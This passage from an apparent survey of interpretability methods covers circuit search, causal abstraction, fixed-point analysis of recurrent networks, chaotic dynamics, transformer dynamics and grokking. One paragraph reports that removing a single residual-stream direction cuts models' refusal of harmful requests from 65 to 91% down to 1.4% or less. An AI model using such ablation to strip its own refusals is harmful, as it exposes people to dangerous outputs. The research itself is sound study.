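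These worst-case results rule out an efficient method that is guaranteed to work on every network. But people routinely solve large instances of other NP-complete problems, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating the single-input version into a form that existing solvers accept. They also acknowledge that trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, though they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Because transformers contain multilayer perceptrons, the results are relevant to searches for neuron-level circuits in language models, but they don't show that any particular circuit in a particular model is infeasible to find.

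### Many valid explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to try every circuit, so the difficulty of search was not an obstacle. They counted how many explanations passed the field's own tests.

They first looked for circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly in isolation. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value always agreed with the neuron's activation. Each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

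Next they worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for its variables in the activations. One of the two candidate algorithms computes "a or b" and "not both", and combines the answers. The other computes "a without b" and "b without a", and checks whether either holds. Both passed every interchange intervention, with a combined total of 159 different placements of their variables in the activations.

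As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit reading. The circuit counts are too low because the search skipped the densest circuits.

The figure of 910,000 overstates the number of rival theories. The four-unit network above happens to contain both candidate algorithms, the first in units 1 and 2 and the second in units 3 and 4. Six of its 16 possible sets of units are sufficient, but four of those are one of these pairs with spare units added. The two pairs aren't really rivals either, because the network runs both algorithms and adds the results, as its formula shows. Tests of sufficiency don't reveal this, because either pair alone passes as a complete explanation. Méloux and colleagues also inflate the total by counting two explanations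 as incompatible if they place the same algorithm on different neurons.

XOR is also an unusually permissive task, because a network has only four inputs to get right. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. But choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. They also tested a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can make such a count for a large language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not carry over to such models, but they want anyone who believes it doesn't to show why.

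### Mappings that fit anything

To match an algorithm to a network, researchers must decide where in the network the algorithm's variables might be. The simplest choice is to assign each variable its own group of neurons, but they often allow more freedom. They pass the internal state h through an invertible map φ and treat some of the new coordinates as the variable. They then overwrite those coordinates with their values from another input, apply φ⁻¹ and run the rest of the network. They count the intervention as a success if the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that locating a variable requires both agreement under interventions and an assignment of separate blocks of coordinates to separate variables.

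*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it, so passing the test does not show which algorithm a network uses. The proof assumes that the possible inputs form a countable set, that no two inputs produce the same state at any layer, that at every layer some state leads to each possible output, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables.

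Roughly, the result holds because a state that is different for every input identifies that input. A flexible enough map can use the state to identify the input, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and pick a state that makes the network produce that output. The map then does the computation that is attributed to the network.

Sutter and colleagues tested this on a task in which a language model reads that two people found something and that one of them is giving it away, and has to name the other. They learned nonlinear maps to fit an algorithm for the task to models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The maps reached 100% success on models with random weights. The researchers could also fit the algorithm to the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task.

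The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a reasonable amount of data. When Sutter and colleagues tested their learned maps on names that weren't in the maps' training data, success was low. The theorem also doesn't apply to linear maps, which most researchers use. In the largest model, success with linear maps rose during training roughly as the model's own accuracy did, as we'd hope if the test measures something about the model.

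Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which maps we allow. They describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, both "same" or both "different". Earlier work had found no groups of neurons that matched the expected algorithm, but rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer was enough to reveal it. They knew of no causal variable in a pretrained language model that needed a nonlinear map, though researchers had found one kind of variable that did in small recurrent networks. Allowing only linear maps therefore looks reasonable, but it remains an assumption about how networks store information. The success of a linear map can't show that nothing important is stored in another way.

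### What a claim about mechanism costs

We can make a claim narrower than the one true explanation, such as "these three heads carry the answer on more than 90% of prompts", and ask how many experiments it takes to establish it. He and colleagues answer this question for a very general class of claims.

Write θ for the true mechanism and θ′ for a mechanism that would make the claim false. An experimenter can choose among several kinds of trial, and spends a share w of the trials on each kind a. Every trial has a probability distribution P over its possible outcomes. The information distance is

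D* = max over w, min over θ′, of Σₐ wₐ KL(P of a under θ ‖ P of a under θ′)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is how much one trial's outcome favours θ over θ′ on average, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of the outcome's probabilities under θ and θ′. D* is therefore the evidence per trial against the false alternative that is hardest to rule out, when the trials are divided in the best way.

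To derive the bound, suppose we want to be wrong at most a fraction α of the time, whatever the mechanism. Then our procedure must assert the claim with probability at most α under any θ′, although it is certain to assert it under θ. A verdict that is 1/α times more probable under θ than under θ′ requires log(1/α) of evidence on average. Each trial provides at most D* on average, so we need at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average. If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough.

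For the claim about three heads, each trial is an interchange intervention that succeeds or fails. The closest false alternative is a success rate of exactly 90%. With α = 0.05, log(1/α) is about 3.0.

| True success rate | Evidence per trial (D*) | Minimum average trials |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0167 | 179 |
| 91% | 0.00057 | about 5,200 |
| 90.1% | 0.0000056 | about 540,000 |

When the gap between the true success rate and the threshold is ten times smaller, telling them apart takes roughly a hundred times as much work. Researchers who estimate the success rate from a batch of prompts avoid this work but make mistakes. He and colleagues found that with 100 prompts, this shortcut led to false claims 38% of the time when the true rate was half a percentage point below the threshold.

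For some quantities, checking a claim can take an enormous amount of work even when the claim seems to hold by a wide margin. One such quantity is integrated information, or φ, which one theory of consciousness uses to measure how far a system works as a whole. The calculation compares many ways of cutting connections between parts of the system and selects the cut that does the least damage per severed connection. φ is the total damage from that cut. Suppose cut A severs two connections and does 0.60 of damage, or 0.30 per connection, while cut B severs four and does 1.24, or 0.31 per connection. The calculation selects A, so φ is 0.60. If a slight change in the weights then lowers B's damage to 1.16, or 0.29 per connection, the calculation selects B and φ jumps to 1.16.

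Close to such a jump, an experimenter has to establish which cut is selected, which gets harder the closer the two cuts are. In one family of networks that He and colleagues studied, φ always exceeded 0.5 by at least 0.389, but D* was 0.594h², where h is the distance to the jump. The minimum number of trials is about 3,150 at h = 0.04 and almost 13 million at h = 0.000625. The size of a circuit can jump in the same way, because researchers use a threshold to select which sets of components are good enough and then report the size of the smallest.

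Gaps in the recording can reduce D* to zero. In a four-unit network with one unit unrecorded, He and colleagues found mechanisms with values of φ from 0 to 1.13 that give identical one-step recordings of the other three. With two hidden units in a five-unit network, the recordings depend only on the product of the two units' reliabilities, measured on the same scale as for the twin networks. Reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 are therefore indistinguishable from 0.64 and 0.5, however long the recording runs. Setting one of the hidden units by hand a single time distinguishes the two cases. Someone with full access can always do this, but an auditor who sees only some of the layers may not be able to.

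### Do complex systems have short explanations?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott draw a much broader conclusion in an essay for AI Frontiers, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that large models are complex systems with huge numbers of weak, nonlinear connections, and that nobody understands such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists, for example, don't follow single molecules. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind is perhaps a kilobyte. If a kilobyte were enough, the model probably wouldn't need terabytes. A summary could still capture the main patterns, but it would lose the unusual cases, where safety problems often arise.

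We can prove by counting that almost no terabyte file has an exact description of 1,000 bytes, because there are at most 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ such descriptions and vastly more possible files. But this result is about arbitrary files, which training doesn't produce. Many weight settings also compute the same function, and an explanation may leave out detail on purpose. Nobody has proved that any particular trained model lacks a short and useful description. Hendrycks and Hiscott say only that such a description seems unlikely, which is a fair judgment but an extrapolation.

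A true statement about a system can also be far shorter than the system. An audit by He and colleagues covered seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, on tasks such as naming a country's capital. They made 224 claims of the form "at most k heads are enough" and predicted how much work each would take to establish. They then tested 223 of the claims and certified 220, using between 32 and 45,000 interventions for each. Such a claim is easier to prove because one good set of heads is enough, however many other sets there are. Proving that no smaller set will do requires ruling out every smaller set. Testing all the single heads in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and testing all the pairs took 100,000 to 300,000.

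The low figures don't include the search for good sets of heads or the pilot tests, which used about 8 million interventions on stored activations. The search didn't have to find the smallest set, so the hardness results of Adolfi and colleagues don't rule it out.

Another of these audits partly supports Hendrycks and Hiscott, who recommend studying patterns spread across many neurons instead of single neurons or circuits. He et al. tested one such pattern, a single direction in the residual stream, in five models that refused 65 to 91% of harmful requests. With the direction removed, the models refused at most 1.4%. The team needed no more than 200 live queries per model to certify that removing some direction stops a model from refusing more than 90% of such requests. The audit thus produced causal knowledge about a safety mechanism without tracing a circuit.

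The objection about unusual cases is harder to answer. A certificate for "more than 90% of prompts" allows failures on nearly a tenth of them. By the same bound, certifying a success rate above 99.9% takes at least 3,000 trials, and above 99.9999% about 3 million, even for a set of heads that never fails. These figures also assume that the test prompts come from the same source as those the model will receive in use, which isn't true when someone is deliberately looking for a prompt that breaks the mechanism.

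A certificate also doesn't show how the heads arrive at the answer they carry. The audited tasks were narrow, with short prompts and one-token answers, and we don't yet know whether small circuits exist for tasks such as writing software or deciding whether to deceive a user. Barez and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to mechanistic work, think it is unclear whether current methods are good enough for the most serious failures that behavioural methods miss.

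## Experiments on systems whose workings are known

We can learn from theorems which mistakes are possible. Researchers can test how well a method of explanation works in practice by trying it on a system they already understand, or on a task simple enough that they know what any solution must contain. One family of methods studies how the internal state changes over time, and it has worked better on small recurrent networks than the theorems might lead us to expect.

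### Finding the states where a network stops

Sussillo and Barak (2012) introduced the basic method in *Opening the Black Box*. A trained recurrent network may have a thousand units and a nonlinear rule F, so we can't write down a formula for its path. But the motion is almost linear close to a fixed point, a state that F leaves unchanged, and we can solve linear systems exactly. Sussillo and Barak therefore search for fixed points, replace F with a linear rule around each one, and use that rule to work out how the network behaves nearby.

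A network with one unit is enough to show the steps. Let its rule be

x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t) + u(t))

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and the input u is usually zero. To search, we measure how far the state moves in one step, q(x) = ½(F(x) − x)², and adjust x downhill until q reaches zero. From different starting values this leads to three fixed points, at 0, 0.96 and −0.96. If we simply ran the network we would find the outer two, because it settles there, but never the one at 0, which the state moves away from.

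Next we take the slope of F at each fixed point. It is 0.17 at ±0.96 and 2 at 0. A push of 0.01 away from 0.96 therefore shrinks to 0.0017 in one step, while the same push away from 0 doubles. In a network with many units the slope becomes a matrix, the Jacobian, whose entries give the effect of a small change in each unit on every unit one step later. Its eigenvalues are the growth factors along particular directions, called modes. The network forgets a push along a mode whose eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size, amplifies it if the eigenvalue is larger than 1, and remembers it if the eigenvalue is close to 1. Complex eigenvalues mean that the state rotates. (Sussillo and Barak write their networks in continuous time, where the dividing line is a real part of zero.)

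The single unit is a one-bit memory. The states at ±0.96 hold the bit, and the unstable state at 0 is the boundary between them. An input pulse of −1.5 takes the unit from 0.96 down to 0.39, and it then returns to 0.96. A pulse of −3 takes it past the boundary to −0.80, and it then settles at −0.96, which flips the bit.

### A memory for three bits

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units on a larger version of this task, with three inputs and three outputs. Each output must hold the sign of the last pulse on its own input, regardless of the other two inputs, so the network needs eight memories. They ran 600 searches for fixed points, starting from states that the network passed through while switching between memories, and found 26.

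Eight of these are attractors, which draw in nearby states and hold the eight memories. Sixteen are saddles with a single unstable direction. A saddle draws in states from a large region along its stable directions, then sends them towards one attractor or another. To check that the network uses saddles to switch between memories, Sussillo and Barak took one transition and varied the strength of the input pulse in small steps. As the pulse grew, the network's path came closer and closer to a saddle, until the state switched to the new memory.

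For comparison, a memory built by hand from three separate copies of the one-unit network would have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 fixed points: 8 attractors, 12 points with one unstable direction, 6 with two and 1 with three. The trained network has more saddles than it needs, sometimes several between the same pair of memories. It also has two points with four unstable directions each, for which Sussillo and Barak saw no obvious use. An engineer would not have designed the network this way, but the method could still describe how it works using 26 points and the paths between them instead of about a million connections.

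The search can also look for states that are only nearly still. Another of their networks had to output the average of the last two pulses, which meant storing two continuous values. It kept them on a two-dimensional sheet of states where the motion was very slow compared with the length of a trial. Only two states were exactly fixed, so a search restricted to fixed points would have missed the sheet. Linearising around a fixed point also worked at some distance from it. In a network that generated sine waves at 51 frequencies, the state circled far from the fixed point at the centre, yet the eigenvalues at that point gave the right frequency.

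All these tasks were deliberately simple, and Sussillo and Barak left open whether the method would help with harder ones. They also knew in advance what to look for, since a three-bit memory must have eight stable states.

### Counting words along a line

Classifying reviews as positive or negative is a more realistic task, and nobody knows beforehand what a network will compute to do it. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained four kinds of recurrent network on this task and then applied fixed-point analysis. The units' activations looked like noise when plotted one by one, but two or three combinations of units accounted for about 90% of the variation. About 500 approximate fixed points lay along a single curve.

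This arrangement is a line attractor. The network's state quickly returns to the line if it is moved off, but stays roughly where it is along the line, so its position can store a number. Words such as "great" push the state towards one end, words such as "horrible" push it towards the other, and neutral words barely move it. The output depends on the final position, so the network more or less counts positive and negative words.

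The eigenvalues show how long the count lasts. A mode with eigenvalue λ fades with a time constant of 1/|ln λ| words. The slowest mode had an eigenvalue of 0.999, or a time constant of about 1,000 words. At that rate, 84% of a word's effect remains after 175 words, the average length of a review. The next modes had time constants of about 100 words, which would leave 17% after the same number of words.

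Counting accounts for most of the networks' accuracy. On Yelp reviews, a simple classifier that ignores word order was right 93.4% of the time, against 95.8% for the best recurrent network. On IMDB film reviews, the simple classifier beat all four kinds of network. Counting probably leaves something out, though, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected it was phrases such as "not bad". A follow-up, *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020), used an artificial language in which "not" affected the next four words and "extremely" only the next one. The trained network again had a line attractor, along with short-lived modes whose durations matched those of the modifiers' effects.

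The linear approximation was much worse at prediction. Over one step, its error was about 10% of the size of the state. These errors accumulated over a whole review, and a linearised network classified far less accurately than the original. A linear model trained from scratch came within about 3% of the original's accuracy, so the drop wasn't because the task needs nonlinearity. The linear approximation is easy to follow and gets the main process right, but we can't run it in place of the network.

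The same mechanism appeared in nearly every combination of network type and dataset, though one plain recurrent network trained on Yelp had an unstable oscillation. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), networks that sort text into N classes store their evidence on an attractor with N − 1 dimensions, such as a line for two classes or a triangle for three.

### What different architectures share

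A task may force networks of any design into the same solution. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, tested this by training 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. The networks covered all 96 combinations of four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of regularisation (a penalty on large weights), with each combination trained from 30 random starts. The tasks were the three-bit memory, the sine wave, and adding up one of two noisy signals while ignoring the other.

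The researchers compared the networks by reducing each one to a graph of its fixed points and the routes between them. For the three-bit memory, these graphs were very similar across all the architectures. The paths also looked alike, each roughly tracing the corners of a cube, but the networks still grouped by architecture and activation function under a standard measure of how well two networks' activations line up. On the adding task, the paths had visibly different shapes, and the measure even gave a higher similarity between untrained and trained networks than between two groups of trained networks. Using it to judge whether two networks compute in the same way would therefore have been badly misleading.

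To add, plain networks held the running total in a single mode with an eigenvalue near 1, while the more elaborate "gated" architectures spread it over many modes. Maheswaranathan and colleagues regard this as essentially the same strategy, but erasing the total would mean intervening on one direction in a plain network and on several in a gated one. The comparison also needed networks with equal numbers of fixed points, so for the three-bit memory the researchers excluded the fewer than 10% that differed, which makes the agreement look somewhat tidier than it was.

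Someone who knows only that a network performs well on a small task could guess the layout of its fixed points, but not which units or how many modes produce that layout.

### A system that nobody can forecast for long

Many models are judged by their output series alone. To see what this can miss, we need a series whose true source we know. The usual choice is a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963:

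dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The system has three fixed points, at (0, 0, 0), (8.5, 8.5, 27) and (−8.5, −8.5, 27), and all three are unstable. The state circles one of the outer points for a while, crosses to the other, and continues this way without ever repeating itself. It stays within a bounded region and approaches a thin, folded set of states called an attractor.

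The largest Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which two nearby states separate. A bounded system is chaotic if this exponent is positive. We compute it by multiplying the Jacobians at successive points along a path, whereas fixed-point analysis uses the Jacobian at a single point. For the Lorenz system the exponent is about 0.9 per unit of time, so a small error grows like e^(0.9t). An error of one millionth of the system's size grows to the size of the whole system in about 15 time units (ln(1,000,000)/0.9 = 13.8/0.9). Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would delay this by less than 8 time units.

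The system has one exponent for each dimension, and the other two are 0 and about −14.5. The negative one is the rate at which states off the attractor fall back onto it. As a check, the three must add up to the rate at which the equations shrink volumes, which is −10 − 1 − 8/3, or about −13.7.

An exact long forecast of such a system would be an unfair test, because even the true equations give different paths if the computer rounds differently. *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data* (2026) gives the example of running the same flow simulation on different numbers of processors. The momentary details soon differ completely, but the long-run statistics should agree. We can therefore test whether a model, left to run by itself, visits the same states as the real system, and equally often. The long-run distribution of states is called the invariant measure.

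### Accurate forecasts from the wrong dynamics

A model can make very small errors at each step and still get the long run wrong, even when the system isn't chaotic. Suppose a system oscillates forever, and a model reproduces it except that the amplitude shrinks by a thousandth at every step. The one-step error is 0.1%, which would be an excellent score on most tests. After 5,000 steps, the model's oscillation has less than 1% of its original amplitude.

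Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, trained several networks on 10,000 points from a Lorenz path. Each network learned to reproduce the motion over 0.01 time units. A fully connected network had an average error below 5% on 8,000 test points, but when run by itself, it followed a path unlike almost any the real system takes.

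They then trained the same kinds of network to match both the next state and the true Jacobian. The distances between distributions in the table measure how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

| Network | Trained to match | Distance between distributions | Error in the three exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | next state | 19.0 | 9.7 |
| Fully connected | next state and Jacobian | 0.68 | 0.01 |
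| Residual | next state | 1.36 | 10.9 |
| Residual | next state and Jacobian | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Fourier neural operator | next state | 10.5 | 22.2 |
| Fourier neural operator | next state and Jacobian | 1.31 | 0.05 |

The Jacobian matters because a rule can give nearly correct values even when its slopes are badly wrong. Adding 0.001 × sin(1000x) to a rule changes no value by more than 0.001, but it changes the slope by up to 1. The slopes determine whether nearby paths separate or merge, and errors in them add up over a long run.

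This remedy requires the true Jacobian, which researchers who have only a recorded series must estimate, and estimating it is computationally demanding in high dimensions. Park and colleagues also found a chaotic map for which matching the Jacobian still gave the wrong statistics. In their theory, an accurate model stays close to some true path, but for certain systems that path can be one the real system would almost never take.

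### Which statistics catch the error

Checking any single statistic can miss a network's errors. The first network in the table got the largest exponent about right but the negative one wrong, so someone who checked only whether it was as chaotic as the true system would have missed the error. The residual network trained only to predict the next state came fairly close to the true distribution, but its exponents were as wrong as the others'.

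Park and colleagues also trained a generative model that reproduced the Lorenz distribution well. But the rule it learned included randomness, which the Lorenz system doesn't have, and its negative Lyapunov exponent was −11.8 instead of −14.5. This difference in exponents would barely change a common estimate of the attractor's dimension, which is 2 + 0.9/14.5, or 2.06, for the Lorenz system and would be 2.08 with −11.8.

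Researchers who reconstruct dynamical systems from data therefore use several tests together. In their position paper *A Dynamical Systems Perspective is Needed to Advance Time Series Modeling* (2026), Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues recommend comparing the model with the original system on the distribution of states, the power spectrum (how strongly the series oscillates at each frequency), the dimension of the attractor and the largest Lyapunov exponent. These tests need long runs, commonly 1,000 to 10,000 steps or more, with the start discarded because the model needs time to settle. Durstewitz and colleagues know of no transformer-based model that passes them.

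Short-term accuracy is easier to measure than long-term behavior, but it can hide differences between models. In *Watch your neighbors* (2026), when the data had little noise, conventionally trained models were competitive on short forecasts even with methods designed to capture long-term behavior.

Some of the useful statistics also depend on access to the model's internals. *Identifiability Guarantees for Drivers and Dynamics of Delayed Physical Systems* (2026) computes exponents from the model's own Jacobian. An outsider can estimate the largest exponent from a long series by finding similar stretches and measuring how fast they diverge. The strongly negative exponent is much harder to estimate this way because the disturbances it describes die out almost before they appear in the series.

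An outside observer can also mistake the dynamics of a system's input for the system's own. If a system just follows an oscillating input, its output oscillates, though it would come to rest without that input. *BRAID* (Vahidi, Sani and Shanechi, 2025) warns that models of brain activity can contain this error if they leave out measured inputs.

An output series can still support surprisingly strong predictions if the data are good. Durstewitz and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a simulated neuron that fired in bursts while one of its parameters slowly changed. The network had seen only the bursting, but it correctly predicted the later switch to steady spiking. They also point out that a system can have several attractors under the same conditions, and a series recorded near one may provide little information about the others.

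Even if a model scored perfectly on all these tests, part of the mechanism would remain unexplained. Lyapunov exponents are useful for comparing a model with reality because they don't depend on the choice of coordinates. For the same reason, we can't use them to identify which units produce the dynamics.

### Dynamics inside language models

These methods are harder to apply to transformers. Researchers can treat depth as time and plot the path of the residual stream. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, found that activations change smoothly across layers and that the path appears to approach an attractor in the lower layers. But each layer has its own weights, so a fixed point of one layer needn't be a fixed point of the next. The path also ends after a few dozen steps, which is too short to measure a Lyapunov exponent.

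Researchers can also mistake a property of random matrices for an effect of training. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) reports that about 98% of the eigenvalues of each layer's average Jacobian are complex in every model studied, and concludes that trained transformers route information through rotating modes. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of those models, the Jacobian is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. If we filled a matrix of this size with independent random numbers from a bell curve, nearly 99% of its eigenvalues would be complex. So the percentage alone is no evidence that training produced the rotation.

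Attempts to interpret the path that a network's internal state takes through its layers have had mixed results. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) tested fixed measures of this motion on various models and datasets. No measure worked on all of them, but a classifier trained on the paths could distinguish valid from invalid reasoning. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) reports that the motion between layers is not enough to determine what the network is computing.

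Looped language models suit the method better because they repeatedly pass the state through the same block of layers. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four of them for 128 loops on school mathematics problems. In three, the state settled into a cycle in which it still changed from layer to layer, but each layer received nearly the same state on every loop. The fourth, Ouro, kept drifting. Its attention patterns looked about as regular as those of the others for the first eight loops and differed only later. In a controlled comparison, unstable models also failed when they ran for more loops than in training. Blayney and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, but a test at the usual number of loops would miss this kind of warning sign.

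The purpose of the more complicated motions is less clear. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) found that the internal state of one of these models, Huginn, settled to a fixed point for many tokens, but orbited for some and drifted steadily for others. It suggested that the drift might count loops. Blayney and colleagues found that the vast majority of tokens reach a fixed point. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) points out that an orbit could be part of the computation or just a disturbance that is slow to fade. It also notes that looped transformers with the same design and task performance can end up with different kinds of motion. Damping the orbit without changing anything else would help to show whether it is part of the computation.

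The most thorough dynamical study of language models is probably Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*. Jones avoided the randomness, the discrete tokens and the growing state of ordinary text generation by keeping the prompt fixed and feeding back an average of all the token vectors, weighted by their probabilities, in place of one sampled token. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, this gives a fixed rule on 896 numbers, and the Jacobian of the whole loop is

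(1/T) × Σ × J

T is the temperature, which sets how even the probabilities are. J is the network's own Jacobian, and Σ is the covariance of the token vectors under the predicted probabilities. When one token has nearly all the probability, Σ is close to zero, so differences die out and the loop repeats a fixed text. Differences can grow when several tokens have substantial probability.

Jones varied the temperature and the strength of a vector added to the residual stream, and found both repetition and chaos in models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In one closely studied region, 30% of the settings were chaotic. When a small change of settings destroys a repeating loop, the state still lingers near where the loop was. Jones used the derivatives to predict how long it would linger, and was right to within one pass around the old loop in 42 of 48 cases.

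When Jones changed only how the computer grouped its requests, which altered the tiny rounding errors, the text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic runs but in only 7 of 192 periodic ones. This result qualifies the earlier point that anyone with the weights can find out what a network does by running it. Jones stresses that ordinary sampled generation is a different system, so these figures don't show that chatbots are chaotic. Jones also explains when the loop repeats itself, but not what the 896 numbers represent.

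### The microprocessor

Fixed-point analysis succeeded on networks that researchers had trained for a known purpose. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording instead tested whether the usual methods of neuroscience would reveal how a chip works. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early Apple and Atari machines and that engineers fully understand. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors, so they could record each one without error while the chip ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

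The first experiment disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. About 1,560 of these changes stopped all three games, and about as many had no effect. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that a game may or may not need, so it would be a mistake to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

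Other methods went wrong in a similar way. Some transistors' activity was strongly related to the brightness of the last pixel drawn, though none of them has the function of representing brightness. A method that compresses many recordings into a few patterns picked out the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing memory. Those are real parts of the design, but finding them doesn't explain how the chip adds two numbers or follows a program. Each analysis produced orderly results that a journal might well have accepted if they had come from a brain.

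Jonas and Kording had complete recordings and could intervene on any part of the system, but they still didn't arrive at an explanation. Full access to a neural network's activations therefore doesn't guarantee an explanation either. Their result is also a reason to try a method on a known system before trusting it on an unknown one.

It is possible to work out such a chip from the inside. Enthusiasts made the simulation possible by photographing a real 6502 and reconstructing its circuits, guided by what they knew about transistors and logic gates. Whole games are also a very crude choice of behaviour to study. An investigator who could write short programs, such as one that adds 2 and 3 and another that adds 2 and 4, would learn far more from each intervention. Researchers who study networks can choose their inputs just as freely.

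The chip also differs from a trained network in two ways. People designed the chip in modules with definite functions, so there was a tidy explanation to find, and a network may not have one. But a network's activations usually vary smoothly, so we can take derivatives and follow small changes, while a transistor in the chip is either on or off. Jonas and Kording didn't test fixed-point analysis, so their results don't show how it would have done.

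## Training the same task many times

Researchers can measure how much the random choices in training matter by training the same network on the same task many times, varying only those choices. McCoy, Min and Linzen did this with BERT, a language model from Google, in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They took 100 copies of the model, gave each a new final layer with random weights, and trained each copy further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

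The researchers then used a diagnostic test made of sentence pairs on which shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to answer that the first sentence implies the second whenever it contains all of the second's words. This fails on "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", since the first doesn't imply the second. Guessing would be right half the time on this test.

| Test | Worst copy | Best copy | Average |
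|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Extra phrase after the subject ("the judge behind the manager") | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passive turned into active | 0% | 4% | 1% |

On average, any two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the standard questions, and all of them failed on passives. But their accuracy on swapped sentences ranged from zero to two thirds. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the better copies used grammar while the worst treated a sentence more or less as a bag of words, and a later team found the two groups in separate regions of low training error.

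Luck in the choice of test questions can't explain a spread this wide. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) trained the same size of BERT 1,000 times on another language task. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, which would fall to an estimated 0.21 with an unlimited supply of questions. So small differences between runs on a standard test come mostly from the choice of questions, but the standard deviation on swapped sentences was 17 points.

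These hundred copies had equal scores but different outputs. McCoy and colleagues exposed the differences with questions that tested for a shortcut they already knew to look for. To find out whether different mechanisms can produce identical outputs, we need a task small enough to test on every possible input.

### Adding on a clock

Modular addition means adding two numbers, dividing by a fixed number (the modulus) and keeping the remainder. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 7 + 8 = 3. With a modulus of 113 there are only 12,769 possible questions, so researchers can check a network's answer to every one.

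Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small one-layer transformer on 30% of these questions. It soon answered all of that 30% correctly but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

The network had learned to add angles. We can follow the method on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is worth 30°, so that 7 becomes 210° and 8 becomes 240°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle:

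7: cosine −0.87, sine −0.50

8: cosine −0.50, sine −0.87

It then combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.43 − 0.43 = 0

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1

A cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 correspond to 90°, which is 3 o'clock. The network doesn't need to compute 15 or subtract 12, because 15 o'clock and 3 o'clock are the same point on the circle. Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score of cos(A + B − 30°c). The score is 1 for 3 o'clock, 0.87 for 2 and 4 o'clock, and −1 for 9 o'clock.

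With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only 3.2° apart, so the answer next to the right one would score 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. The network separates them better by using several circles with larger steps between consecutive numbers. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places, which they call its key frequencies. If we add the five cosines with equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the next number scores about −2.

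To test this account, Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies from the network. Removing the five key frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. A weighted sum of the five cosines also reproduced 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Unlike most explanations of trained networks, this one meets all three standards because it predicts the outputs, identifies their causes and is short enough to understand.

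With this account, researchers could also see progress that didn't show in the network's answers. Nanda and colleagues looked for the key frequencies in earlier snapshots of the network and found them growing steadily while accuracy on unseen questions was still low. Accuracy jumped only after weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had removed the memorized answers. However, Barez and colleagues point out that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier snapshots. Someone watching a network learn a new task wouldn't know what to measure.

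### A second way to add

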